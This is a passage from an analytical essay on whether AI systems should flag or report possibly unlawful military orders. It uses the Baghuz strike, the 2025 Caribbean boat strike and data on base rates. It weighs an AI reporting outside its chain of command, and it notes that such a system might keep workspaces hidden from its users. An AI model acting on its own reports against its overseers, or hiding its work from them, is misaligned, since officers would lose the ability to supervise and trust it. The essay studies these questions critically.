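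The essay warns that AI systems could produce an enormous number of false positives because they may have less context than employees and may be worse at judging how strong their evidence is. These false positives would make legitimate reports hard to notice. The essay recommends limiting how far people act on the reports while their reliability is uncertain. It also acknowledges that outside reports could reveal sensitive information and that unreliable ones could erode trust. The systems might need workspaces that their users cannot see to avoid alerting a wrongdoer. Those workspaces could make a badly behaved model harder to supervise, and an army would have even more reason to worry about a system that hid some of its work from the officers using it.

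### When the chain of command is the problem

Supporters of outside reports have a strong reply, which is that an internal question works only if the person who receives it wants to obey the law. A commander who has ordered the killing of prisoners can dismiss the question, and so can her superiors if they approved the order. *AIs as Whistleblowers* makes the same point about companies, where internal channels can fail if misconduct reaches too high or is too widespread.

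A broken internal channel raises M, the harm from a miss, and so lowers the threshold for reporting outside. If honest officers would stop 80% of unlawful attacks after an internal question, an outside report could prevent at most the remaining 200 units of harm, and it would be justified only if the flag had more than a 50% chance of being right. If no one inside would stop the attack, the report could prevent all 1,000 units, and the threshold would fall to 17%. Concealment may also allow further crimes. If a miss led to 5,000 units of harm, the threshold would be about 4%, low enough to justify reporting on a flag that is right 5.6% of the time.

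The flag would be no more accurate than before, so about seventeen of every eighteen reports would still concern lawful orders, and the officers involved would still face suspicion. The system would also have to work out whether the chain of command was corrupt, often from the same incomplete files. Suppose superiors are complicit in one unlawful order in five. Only about 1% of the flags would then concern an unlawful order that an internal question could not stop. Those cases alone would justify the outside reports only if each miss did nearly 18,000 units of harm.

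Independent evidence, such as survivors' accounts of earlier killings by the same unit, could raise the probability that the order is unlawful. A commander's refusal to answer a question is weaker evidence, because she might be protecting an informant or a deception plan.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on which outsider receives the report. An inspector general with the right security clearance can read a secret file without making it public, and can close a mistaken case quietly. If that reduced the harm from a wrong report from 200 units to 30, the threshold would be about 3%, and a flag that is right 5.6% of the time would exceed it. A report to the press would be much harder to justify. But an inspector general who answers to the defence secretary may not help much if the secretary approved the order. Even a more independent office may not act, which is why the military lawyer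 who complained about the Baghuz strike eventually took his case to the Senate.

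## Do missing facts change the verdict? Two disputed strikes

The Baghuz strike is a useful test of the objection about missing facts. Military staff who watched it on video feared that they had seen a war crime, but a general who later examined the classified record concluded that they had not. A US attack on a boat in the Caribbean in 2025 led to a similar dispute. Officials offered facts that they said justified the order, and many lawyers answered that those facts could not justify it. Some of the people making these judgments had only footage and a partial account of the order, roughly what a reviewing system might have.

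### What the drones showed at Baghuz

In March 2019 the Islamic State (ISIS) was defending its last piece of territory, near the Syrian village of Baghuz, where thousands of fighters and their relatives were trapped together. Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* reproduces and annotates US Central Command's 2021 account. Before dawn on 18 March, as many as 200 ISIS fighters attacked the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led militia allied with the United States. After 10 a.m. an SDF unit close to being overrun asked for air strikes. The SDF reported that the area was clear of civilians, and the nearest US special forces said they could see none.

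The strike cell, the team that directed the air attacks, had one US drone left overhead. The team could not make out any civilians in the drone's standard-definition video. An F-15 jet then dropped three 500-pound bombs.

A second drone was filming the same place in high definition, but the strike cell did not know about it. According to the New York Times, which Just Security quotes, staff at an air operations centre in Qatar watched the drone's live video in disbelief. An Air Force intelligence officer called over a military lawyer, who ordered the crews to preserve their video and told his superiors that the strike was a possible war crime. His warning was the weaker of the two kinds of flag, a claim that an order may have been unlawful.

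On 5 August 2019 the Defense Department inspector general's hotline received a complaint about the strike. Gene Tate, an evaluator in that office, reviewed the available footage. He saw a large group of women and children huddled away from the fighting, and he counted about two people with weapons. This footage gave him a better view of the ground than the commander had. But he could not find the recording from the low-resolution drone that the strike cell had used, so he could not see what the commander had seen.

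The inspector general's report then stalled, and someone removed every mention of the strike from it, according to RallyPoint, a military networking site that reposted the Times investigation. Tate said he criticised the lack of action and eventually lost his job over it.

### What General Garrett concluded

After the Times published its findings in November 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin appointed General Michael Garrett to review the case. Garrett's staff of 20, including four generals, examined 124 documents, 25 reports and 29 hours of video. His public summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Executive Summary* (2022), clears the ground force commander who authorised the strikes of any violation of the law of war.

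Garrett accepted that the bombs had hit civilians. But the commander had repeatedly received confirmation that there were none in the area, and had relied, through no fault of his own, on data that was "not fully accurate". The law judges a commander by what he could reasonably have known beforehand, so Garrett concluded that the decision was lawful. He agreed with the decision to close the hotline complaint as unsubstantiated, and wrote that some of the complaint's assertions were based on inaccurate or false information.

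Garrett was more critical of what followed. Several levels of command had missed deadlines and left the case open, which kept it out of reports to Congress. He found no evidence that anyone had done this to hide the strike.

If Garrett is right, the decisive fact was what other people had told the commander, which no camera could have recorded. The staff in Qatar were correct about who was on the ground and mistaken only if they concluded from this that the strike was illegal. A system watching the same pictures could have made the same mistake. More usefully, it could have told the strike cell before the bombs fell that a second drone was overhead.

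A complaint found "unsubstantiated" may still have been worth making. Garrett confirmed that civilians were within the blast radius, that the commander's information was wrong and that officers had mishandled the reporting. An inspector general could have learned all of this from the complaint even if its central accusation was false.

### Who counted as a fighter

Officials gave two very different accounts of the people the bombs killed. The second came from a Pentagon spokesman, whose figures EA WorldView reported in May 2022.

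| Account | Enemy fighters killed | Civilians killed | Status unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command, 2021 | At least 16 | At least 4 | More than 60 casualties |
| Pentagon spokesman, 2022 | 52 (51 men and a child) | 4 (a woman and three children) | None mentioned |

The spokesman also listed 17 wounded: 11 women and four children as civilians, and two men as fighters.

In 2021 Central Command said it could not classify the unresolved casualties because the video showed several armed women and at least one armed child. It thought most of the dead were probably fighters, but the strikes had very probably killed more civilians than the four it had identified. The later count includes no civilian deaths beyond those four.

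The spokesman's figures list all 53 dead and wounded men as enemy fighters. According to the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2022), US officials told the Times that the military had classified every adult man at the site as a fighter, armed or not. The figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it, because every man there may have been a fighter. CIVIC objected that the classification ignored the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt, which the Pentagon did not add to its Law of War Manual until the following year.

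A count made after the strike does not settle whether the order was lawful, because the commander did not have it when he gave the order. But the same assumption could have affected the reports he received before the strike. If the people who told him the area was clear of civilians were ignoring unarmed men, those reports were less reliable than they seemed. Just Security asks what definition of a civilian the strike cell was using, and the published summary does not include one.

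### What the critics dispute

Human Rights Watch (2022), in *US: Flawed Military Review of Civilian Casualties in Syria*, found no sign that Garrett's team had spoken to anyone outside the US military. It suspected that the reviewers worked from the same incomplete information as the people who ordered the strike. It also said the military had apparently relied on wrong information from its Syrian allies instead of verifying it properly. Shiel, who works for CIVIC, objects in *The Failures of the Baghuz Strike Investigation* that the public has only a two-page summary of the military's classified review of itself. Her complaint is mostly that outsiders cannot check the conclusion, rather than that she can show it is false.

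Tate disputes the findings from personal knowledge. Garrett said the incident was reported late, but Tate, speaking for the staff who had handled the case, replied, "We believe there was no reporting" (Common Dreams, 2022). The same article cites a Times finding that one strike cell in the task force, Talon Anvil, reportedly killed and wounded civilians at ten times the rate of similar units. An investigator should therefore have started with more suspicion than she would for an average unit, although that rate is not evidence about these particular bombs.

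The central legal question is whether the commander's trust in his information was reasonable. After the first military investigation, Central Command began requiring high-definition video for similar strikes and required strike cells to coordinate with any coalition surveillance aircraft nearby. Just Security treats these changes as close to an admission that feasible precautions had existed and nobody had taken them. This goes a little too far, because better video may be feasible as a general requirement but not when an allied unit is about to be overrun. But asking whether anyone else had a drone overhead might have taken only a moment, so the coordination requirement is better evidence for the critics than the video requirement.

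The report from the US special forces is also ambiguous. They may have looked at the target area and seen no civilians, or been unable to see it at all. The Times said an independent videographer's footage suggested troops on the ground might not have been able to see the group. If the commander knew that, his reliance on their report would be much harder to defend. Garrett's 124 documents probably contain the answer.

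### Two survivors in the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a speedboat in the Caribbean carrying 11 people, whom officials accused of smuggling drugs. It was the first strike in a long campaign. TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed in Caribbean operation* describes the classified video, citing two people familiar with it. They said the first blast killed nine people and broke the boat apart. Two men survived on the severed bow, shirtless, unarmed and without communications equipment. They tried to turn the hull over but failed.

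Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that the two survivors waved their arms while a US aircraft filmed them. Five people familiar with the official briefings thought the men were asking for help or trying to surrender. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, had them under observation for about 41 minutes before he ordered another strike. Three more munitions hit the wreckage and killed both men.

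Early accounts focused on an order from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Washington Post reported that he gave a spoken directive before the attack, which one source summarised as "to kill everybody", and that Bradley ordered the second strike to comply with it. On 4 December Bradley told lawmakers in closed briefings that he had received no such order. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, both said so, according to the public radio station KHSU (2025). Hegseth said he watched the first strike live and then went to his next meeting.

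Bradley gave other reasons for the second strike. Anderson and Orpett (2025) report in *The Troubling Defense of the Second Strike* that he wanted to destroy the remains of the boat because part of it was afloat and still held cocaine. He also said the survivors could hypothetically have reached safety and gone back to trafficking. According to a news report quoted in Techdirt's *Recent Boat Strike Sure Looks Like A War Crime* (2025), all 11 people were on an internal list of "narco-terrorists" whom US officials had decided they could lawfully kill.

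Bradley also consulted his command's top lawyer before the second strike. A lawmaker told Turse anonymously that, by Bradley's account, she had judged the strike lawful and nobody in the room had objected. Her actual advice is not public. A US official told Turse that Bradley had not regarded the waving as a "two-arm surrender".

### Why many lawyers call the second strike unlawful

President Trump's administration says that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that the laws of war therefore apply. Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors* rejects this, arguing that the cartels are not organised armed groups in the legal sense and were not fighting the United States. Human rights law would then govern the strikes, and it permits lethal force only in narrow circumstances, mainly against an imminent threat to life. The article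 finds "no plausible argument" that killing the two survivors was lawful, if the reported facts are correct.

The article also explains why the result would be the same in a real war. The Law of War Manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of clear illegality. The article cites a German court's 1921 judgment about the *Llandovery Castle*, a Canadian hospital ship that a U-boat sank in 1918. The U-boat's commander claimed he believed the ship was carrying American airmen. That could have mattered to the decision to sink it, but his crew then fired on survivors in lifeboats. The judges convicted the defendants despite their orders, because the rule against killing shipwrecked people was simple and everyone knew it.

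Anderson and Orpett are somewhat more cautious. They examine two exceptions that Bradley seems to have relied on. A shipwrecked person loses protection by continuing to fight, and a proportionate attack on a military objective may lawfully kill protected people nearby. They doubt that either exception applies. They allow that some unknown fact might vindicate the decision, but say that none is evident in the public record.

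Cotton made the main argument for the other side, saying that the men were trying to right a boat loaded with drugs "so they could stay in the fight" and that the strikes were "entirely lawful" (Michigan Public, 2025). Himes called the footage one of the most troubling things he had seen in public service. Both men had seen the same video, so missing footage cannot be the only reason they disagree. They differ over whether smuggling counts as fighting, and whether two men with a broken boat could still do it.

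### What GenAI.mil reportedly answered

The Pentagon launched its chatbot platform GenAI.mil, initially with Google's Gemini, a few days after Bradley's briefings. Almost immediately, someone posted a screenshot of an exchange with it on an Air Force Reddit forum, which Straight Arrow News was the first to report. Wilkins, in *Hegseth's New Pentagon AI Is Telling Military Personnel His Boat Strike Was Completely Illegal*, reproduces the exchange and adds that the outlet found a military source with access to the chatbot who got a similar answer.

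The user asked the chatbot whether a hypothetical commander had violated Defense Department policy. The commander had ordered a missile strike on a boat he suspected of carrying drugs. Two survivors were clinging to the wreckage, and he ordered another missile "to blow up the survivors". The chatbot replied that several of his actions clearly violated policy and the laws of armed conflict. It called the second order "unambiguously illegal" and said a service member would have to disobey it.

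This is weak evidence about the model, because it comes from an anonymous user's screenshot and one unnamed person's similar result, and neither shows how often the model would repeat the answer. The case was also widely reported, and the question closely resembled the manual's own example, so the chatbot might have recognised either. Nobody seems to have tested the chatbot on a similar but lawful order, such as one to fire on a damaged boat whose crew was still shooting.

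The user also left out most of the justifications officials later offered. We can test whether each one matters by assuming the omitted justification is true and asking whether the second order would then be lawful.

| Fact missing from the question | Could it make the second order lawful? |
|---|---|
| The president had declared an armed conflict with the cartels | No. It would change which body of law applies, but the laws of war also protect shipwrecked people |
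| All 11 people were on a target list | No. Even a confirmed enemy fighter gains protection when shipwrecked |
| Other traffickers might rescue the men | No. Almost any shipwrecked fighter might be rescued and return to the war |
| The men were trying to right the hull | Only if this was a hostile act, which requires treating smuggling as an attack and the men as able to continue it |
| The target was the cocaine in the wreckage | Possibly, if the drugs were a military objective and destroying them was worth two protected lives |
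| The men waved at the aircraft | No. If they were surrendering, this would be a second reason to protect them |
| A military lawyer reportedly approved the strike | No. Her advice could affect who deserves blame, but it could not make an unlawful attack lawful |

The cocaine is the most important omission, because the user's wording ruled it out. An order "to blow up the survivors" makes the men the target, whereas Bradley said he was aiming at the boat. The chatbot's answer was right for the order it received, but an answer about the order Bradley described would also have had to take proportionality into account. If that order had mentioned only the wreckage, a system without the video would have had no information about the two men.

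That would probably not have made the order lawful. Anderson and Orpett point out that the boat was inoperable, that any remaining drugs had been in the water for 41 minutes, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had said US forces could have intercepted the boat instead of attacking it. They also mention reports that the boat had turned away from the United States before the first missile strike. Destroying the wreck therefore offered very little military advantage, even if one accepts that drugs can be a military objective. But that is a judgment of degree, and "unambiguously" is too strong a word for it if the cocaine really was the target.

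Two other missing details count against the order. Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform, It Immediately Starts Flagging Pete Hegseth's War Crimes* notes that the chatbot reached its answer without knowing about the waving. The user also didn't mention the 41-minute delay, which left time to deliberate and to consider a rescue. The alleged directive to kill everybody matters less than the early coverage suggested. That order was unlawful in itself if Hegseth gave it, but the second strike needs its own justification even if he did not.

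The verdict would have been different if one of the men had picked up a rifle and aimed it at US forces, because he would no longer have been protected. The White House has said the second strike was "in self-defense", but the people who described the video said the men were unarmed.

The verdict on the first missile, by contrast, depends heavily on what the user omitted. The chatbot said that "several" of the commander's actions were violations, which presumably included his attack on a boat he merely suspected of carrying drugs. If the United States were at war with the people aboard, and they were fighters, the first strike could have been lawful. Most experts reject that premise, but a soldier's superiors would have decided that kind of question for him. Missing facts can therefore matter much more for one order than for another within the same answer, and the screenshot gives no sign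 that the chatbot distinguished them.

### What official inquiries have settled

Congress's inquiries into the second strike ended quickly. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported on 18 December that the Republican chairmen of both armed services committees were satisfied and would not continue them. Senator Roger Wicker said he saw no evidence of war crimes. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on Wicker's committee, asked for an independent command investigation. In *Reed Statement on Congressional Investigation of Trump's Boat Strike Campaign*, he complained that the department was still withholding documents, including the orders that governed the operation.

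The official reviews in 2026 dealt with other questions. The Pentagon's inspector general announced in May that it would evaluate whether the military had followed its targeting procedures, but the evaluation will not examine legality, according to The Korea Times' *US military says 5 killed by strike on alleged drug boat in eastern Pacific* (2026). US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, paused its strikes in late June, partly to review its procedures. It resumed them in August with new guidance on identifying boats, according to an inspector general's report described in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade*. The command would not say what had changed. Better identification of boats would not affect the argument about the two survivors, since Bradley knew they were there.

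In September, Ben Saul, a United Nations special rapporteur, described the campaign's attacks as "serial extrajudicial killings". By contrast, the Pentagon's latest civilian casualty report claims that the boat strikes killed no civilians, according to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026). As at Baghuz, a zero or near-zero count may depend more on how officials define a civilian than on new facts about the dead.

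Hegseth again called the strikes lawful in November (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes 'lawful' and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*), and House Republicans blocked an attempt to impeach him, 211 votes to 204. By early December the campaign had killed at least 250 people, according to Alaska Native News' *6 Killed in Caribbean Boat Bombing as Trump, Hegseth Continue 'Murder' Spree on High Seas*.

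### When "you lack the context" is an answer

In both cases, officials could truthfully tell their critics that the critics had not seen all the evidence. At Baghuz this was a serious legal argument, because credible assurances that no civilians were present would clear the commander, even though everyone watching the better video could see women and children. In the boat case, most of the claimed facts do not change the verdict. The cocaine is the most likely to change it, but only if several doubtful assumptions hold.

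A machine could make this comparison without access to classified files. When an officer answers its flag by claiming some further fact, the system can assume the claim is true and apply the rule again. If the order would still be unlawful, the claim gives no reason to withdraw the flag. If the order would become lawful, the verdict depends on whether the claim is true. This method would have worked fairly well for the boat strike, but at Baghuz it would have led to a question that only people with the classified file could answer.

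The method also fails if the officer says only that a secret justification exists, because an outsider cannot tell whether it does. Garrett wrote that his review was thorough and that the need to protect sources and methods limited what he could say. That may well be true, but the public cannot check his conclusion against the video. It also cannot read the classified legal opinion behind the boat strikes or watch the full recording of the second strike.

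Someone independent with the right clearances could check the facts on the public's behalf. Tate had roughly that job for Baghuz, and by his account the inspector general's office suppressed his work. For the boat strikes, lawmakers from both parties saw the video, but the committees stopped investigating before Reed had the documents he wanted.

Secrecy also makes it hard to measure how accurate a machine's flags are. Flags on both strikes would probably count as false alarms if they were scored by the official outcomes, since Garrett cleared the Baghuz commander and the committee chairmen accepted Bradley's explanation. If the standard were the views of outside lawyers, the boat flag would count as correct and Baghuz might remain undecided. The same uncertainty affects any count of unlawful orders.

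## How rare are unlawful orders?

No government or researcher appears to have published a count of unlawful orders for any armed force. The US services publish yearly court-martial figures, but these cover trials and convictions. A military judge usually decides whether an order was lawful only after a soldier has disobeyed it, or has obeyed it and faces trial for the result. Most soldiers who doubt an order would rather avoid both situations. *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the US watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, recommends that people who refuse orders be tried outside the chain of command that gave the orders.

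Counting unlawful orders would also require a clear definition, which US military law lacks, as Maurer complains. Two lawyers who read the same thousand orders could therefore disagree on how many were unlawful.

Most of the available figures measure something other than how often orders are unlawful. Some count civilians killed in attacks that may have been lawful. Others count crimes that soldiers committed without an order from headquarters, or troops who doubted an order that no court ever ruled on. The figures also have different denominators. An army issues vast numbers of orders to repair trucks, move fuel and change the guard, so the unlawful share of all orders is probably far lower than the unlawful share of strikes. A chatbot that a whole headquarters uses would receive many of those routine orders, while targeting software would receive only strikes.

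### The files on the air war

The largest body of evidence on strikes comes from the US-led campaign against Islamic State. Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, analysed the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The New York Times had sued for these assessments and received 1,311 of at least 2,866.

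Each assessment began with an allegation, usually from a charity, a news outlet or social media. Reviewers found the allegation credible in 216 cases, meaning that the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. This standard did not address whether anyone broke the law. None of the files contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. One mentioned a "possible violation" of the rules of engagement, because someone had breached the procedure for identifying a target. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law of war, so even this strike may have been lawful.

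Khan and a sociologist had earlier investigated 103 strikes in a sample area of northern Iraq. The Global Investigative Journalism Network article *How the NYT’s Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* reports that one in five had killed a civilian, 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. The Pentagon's rate was therefore about one in 155.

| What the figure counts | Out of | Share |
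|---|---|---|
| Possible breach of the rules of engagement | 1,311 casualty assessments | 0.08% |
| Possible breach of the rules of engagement | 216 credible assessments | 0.5% |
| Credible civilian casualties | 1,311 casualty assessments | 16% |
| Strikes that killed a civilian, by the Pentagon's count | All strikes | 0.6% |
| Strikes that killed a civilian, by Khan's field count | 103 strikes in one area | 20% |

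These figures give some idea of how uncertain the base rate of unlawful strikes is, but none of them is that rate. If the files the Times did not receive resembled those it did, the full set would contain about two possible breaches. The coalition reported about 29,000 strikes in Iraq and Syria in those years, so official reviewers would have found a possible breach in roughly one strike in 13,000.

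Counting every strike that killed a civilian as unlawful would err in the other direction, making the base rate too high, at 20%. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon was fired. Better surveillance might have saved some of them, but an order to attack a military objective does not become unlawful because a motorcyclist rides into view seconds before impact.

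Other cases are harder to excuse. In July 2016, US special operations forces bombed what they believed were three staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that the bombs had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers. The lawfulness of the order depends on what the people who gave it had done to find out who was in the houses.

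With the illustrative error rates used earlier, fewer than 1% of flags would be correct at a base rate of one in 13,000, and more than 90% would be correct at a base rate of 20%. The air-war figures alone therefore don't show whether the alarm would be nearly useless or very good.

### Ten deaths and no violation

A US drone strike in Kabul shows that an attack can be disastrous without being officially recorded as unlawful. On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, the drone fired a missile at a car in a residential courtyard. US officials said they had destroyed a vehicle full of explosives, but the missile had killed ten members of one family, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Journalists who retraced his day found that the suspicious-looking containers he had loaded into the car probably held water. The military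 admitted its mistake about three weeks after the strike.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reported in November that the strike had not violated any law, including the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. Drone video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although he thought viewers could easily have missed this at the time. The Pentagon did not punish anyone for the strike.

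A count of civilian deaths would therefore include ten from Kabul, while an official count of unlawful strikes would include none. As at Baghuz, the two counts are consistent, because the law judges people by what they could reasonably have known. A spokesman for US Central Command applied the same principle to the war against Islamic State when he told Khan that an "honest mistake" based on the best available information was not in itself a reason for discipline.

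How much care was reasonable is still a matter of judgment. Analysts had watched the car for about eight hours, and a stricter reviewer might have concluded that someone should have used that time to find out who owned it. Said was also judging people from his own department and its sister services. If his reviewers had required more proof of care, they could have found illegality on the same facts.

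Errors were unusually easy to discover in Kabul because reporters could reach the house and collect security-camera footage from Ahmadi's workplace. Reviewers of strikes on Islamic State interviewed witnesses or survivors in only two of the cases Khan examined.

### Killings that the first reports hid

Australian special forces fought in Afghanistan for years without their headquarters recording a pattern of murder. In 2016 the inspector general of the Australian military asked Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, to investigate persistent rumours. In November 2020 his inquiry reported credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, none of them in the heat of battle. It linked 25 current or former members of the forces to the crimes as perpetrators or accessories. "Credible information" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court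 needs, but the inquiry had questioned hundreds of witnesses, often more than once.

Earlier reports had presented many of the dead as fighters killed in action. Some soldiers carried spare weapons or radios, which they called throwdowns, to place beside a body before photographing it. When Afghans complained, officers often attributed the complaints to Taliban propaganda or a wish for compensation. Before the inquiry, anyone who estimated the rate of unlawful killing from the earlier reports would have put it close to zero.

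Some of the killings did follow orders. Brereton described a practice called blooding, in which a patrol commander, typically a corporal or sergeant, told a junior soldier to shoot a prisoner to get his first kill. Such an order is manifestly unlawful, but the patrol commander gave it aloud in an Afghan compound, so software at headquarters would have had nothing to flag. The inquiry did not find that officers at headquarters knew about the crimes, let alone ordered them.

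The killings would barely have changed the base rate of unlawful orders among those that software at headquarters would have checked, and more accurate software would not have found them. A system that read the reports afterwards might have flagged the same radio beside several bodies, for example, but that would have been detecting fraud in a report rather than judging an order.

### Troops who ask for advice

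Some evidence comes from troops who doubted their orders at the time. The Orders Project, founded in 2020, puts US service members in touch with independent lawyers. According to its sourcebook, doubts are likely to be most common during political transitions, when senior commanders, their lawyers and their priorities may all change, and whenever the military operates inside the United States.

Both conditions applied in 2025. That November, Nawaz, Sagalyn and colleagues, in *Military personnel seek legal advice on whether Trump-ordered missions are lawful*, interviewed Frank Rosenblatt, whose institute ran the project. He said calls had risen over the previous three months but gave no number. Most callers were officers. Some were staff officers with a minor role in the strikes on alleged drug boats, who felt pressure from their superiors to change a "nonconcur" to a "concur" on planning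 documents. Rosenblatt thought enlisted troops called less because they trusted that someone had already checked an order. On the facts then public, he would not call the boat-strike orders manifestly unlawful.

His colleague Brenner Fissell later said that he had received no calls from officers involved in those strikes, according to The New Republic's *Military Officials Freaked Out After Trump’s First Boat Strike*. The two accounts may be compatible, since Rosenblatt's callers neither took part in the operations nor approved them. Fissell thought people were afraid to step out of line. If so, the lack of calls is poor evidence that troops have no doubts.

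The GI Rights Hotline advises troops on leaving the military, among other things. One organisation that helps run it took on more than 80 new clients in March 2026, the first full month of the war against Iran. That was almost twice its total for an average year, according to NPR's *There's growing disquiet in the military. The Iran war made it worse* (2026), and equals about one in 16,000 of the 1.3 million people enlisted. The New Republic's *Conscientious Objectors Trying to Flee Military Skyrocket Under Trump* later put the organisation's total since February at about 140, against 50 in a normal year. Raw Story's *Calls to military hotline hit record* (2026) reported in November that calls to the hotline had more than doubled after the strikes on Iran began.

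These figures count people, and many of the callers were not questioning a particular order. A counsellor interviewed in Between The Lines' *Rising Number of U.S. Troops Seek Exit Over Trump’s Wars* said that for many callers the trouble began with footage of the war in Gaza, where US troops were not fighting. A caller can also be wrong about the law. The New Republic reports that one service member told MS NOW no reading of international law would allow an attack on civilian bridges. That claim is too broad, because a bridge that carries an enemy's ammunition can be a military objective.

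Surveys can reach troops who wouldn't call a hotline. In June 2025 researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 818 active-duty US service members about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. About four in five understood that they had this duty, while 9% said they would obey any order. When asked for examples of an obviously unlawful order, about a quarter described an order to harm civilians, which was the most common answer, and some mentioned torturing prisoners. These are close to the manual's examples, which suggests that many troops would recognise the clearest cases. The answers are little evidence of how often such orders occur, and people can find it much easier to refuse an order in a questionnaire than in front of a superior. Carrie Lee, a former professor at the US Army War College, told The War Horse, a news site about the military, that the bar for disobeying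 was "very high".

An older survey is more useful on frequency because it asked about experience. In 2006, a US Army mental health team questioned soldiers and marines in Iraq, and nearly a third said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. These situations may not have involved orders, but the result makes it plausible that doubtful cases are far more common than unlawful orders, as in the earlier example with 500 ambiguous orders and 10 unlawful ones.

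### Experts who cannot agree on a number

Even a complete archive of strike orders would not produce an agreed base rate if experts disagreed about which orders were unlawful. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested whether experts agree about proportionality. They surveyed 289 academics in 11 countries who specialised in the law or ethics of war, 234 US and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each person read two wartime scenarios and answered questions about how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

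The researchers tested reliability by asking whether experts gave similar answers, whether they responded to relevant facts, and whether they resisted irrelevant influences. Academics and officers, unlike members of the public, responded well to relevant facts and understood the principle in the abstract. But neither group of experts agreed reasonably well on how to apply it.

The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports that the level of agreement within each group differed greatly between Americans and non-Americans, and that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than US officers. Officers' answers to a questionnaire do not show how they would behave in a war. Also, two of the researchers who presented the result have Israeli affiliations, and one of them helped draft the Israeli military's ethical code. The lack of agreement does not depend on the comparison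 between Israeli and US officers, though, because academics also disagreed among themselves.

Critics might object that the experiment's two short scenarios leave out too much. According to Just Security's *“Proportionate” Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*, Blank, Corn and Jensen raised this objection to a different survey on collateral damage, and also objected that it asked people to judge the consequences of attacks instead of the results a commander anticipated. Thin scenarios could exaggerate disagreement if each expert imagined different missing details. But everyone in the experiment received the same facts, whereas real reviewers often have different files. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the philosophical implications, treats the disagreement as a reason to doubt that experts can give practical guidance on such questions.

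When lawyers disagree about whether an order is lawful, the number of false alarms a developer records depends on which lawyer the developer consults. In an invented example, ten lawyers each name the most civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a particular command post, and their answers are 0, 2, 5, 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50. A commander orders a strike that she expects to kill 12 civilians. Six of the lawyers consider the order unlawful and four consider it lawful. If a machine flags the order, a developer who consulted one of the six would record a correct flag, and a developer who consulted one of the other four would record a false alarm.

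A better model would not solve this. If a machine copied one of these lawyers perfectly, a randomly chosen colleague from the remaining nine would agree with it about this order only 47% of the time. Testers could treat the majority's view as correct, but the split was only six to four, and a different panel might well favor the other side. Without an agreed answer for orders like this one, testers cannot say whether a flag is false, so neither the false-alarm rate nor the base rate has a definite value.

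The difficulty shrinks toward the extremes. All ten lawyers would object to a strike expected to kill 100 people, and nine of the ten would accept one expected to kill one person. Since the experts did respond to relevant facts, testers could also check whether a machine becomes more critical as expected deaths rise and the target stays the same. Amichai Cohen, a law professor quoted by the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus less on the number of deaths and more on the process before and after an attack. People can agree more easily on whether a commander's staff estimated the civilian harm at all than on whether twelve deaths were too many.

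### Why official findings are probably too low

The institutions that investigate unlawful orders are often the ones that gave them. In many of Khan's cases, the command that had approved a strike also investigated it. Reviewers dismissed reports of deaths because video showed no bodies in the rubble, even when the footage was too short to establish anything. They dropped a claim about 30 deaths in Siha, a neighbourhood of Mosul, because they could not find the place, according to GIJN, though the Times found it on Google Maps as "Sihah".

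The military also missed chances to find patterns. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, analysed the files for a 2018 study on civilian deaths, but almost all of his findings were removed before the study was finished. Reviewers recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12% of the credible cases. Violations that nobody investigates aren't counted, which is another reason to give little weight to the finding of only one possible breach in 1,311 files.

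Soldiers do not always report what they see. In the 2006 survey in Iraq, only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Brereton's inquiry met a similar reluctance among Australian soldiers, who were strongly loyal to their patrols.

Correcting the count of unlawful orders by the same factor as the count of deaths would be a mistake. Khan's visits to strike sites showed that the military had missed many dead civilians, but not what each commander could have known. Some of the missed deaths will have come from lawful attacks. Some allegations are also false, for instance because a different air force dropped the bomb.

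Even after a very large correction, unlawful strikes would be fairly rare in this campaign. If official reviewers missed violations as badly as they missed deaths in the northern Iraq sample, the rate would rise 31-fold, from one strike in 13,000 to about one in 420. About 10% of the flags from the system in the earlier example would then be right. There is no particular reason to think 31 is the correct factor, and the true one could be larger. But for most flags on ordinary US strikes to be right, the rate would have to be much higher than one in 420, and so far nobody has produced evidence that it is.

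### When unlawful orders come together

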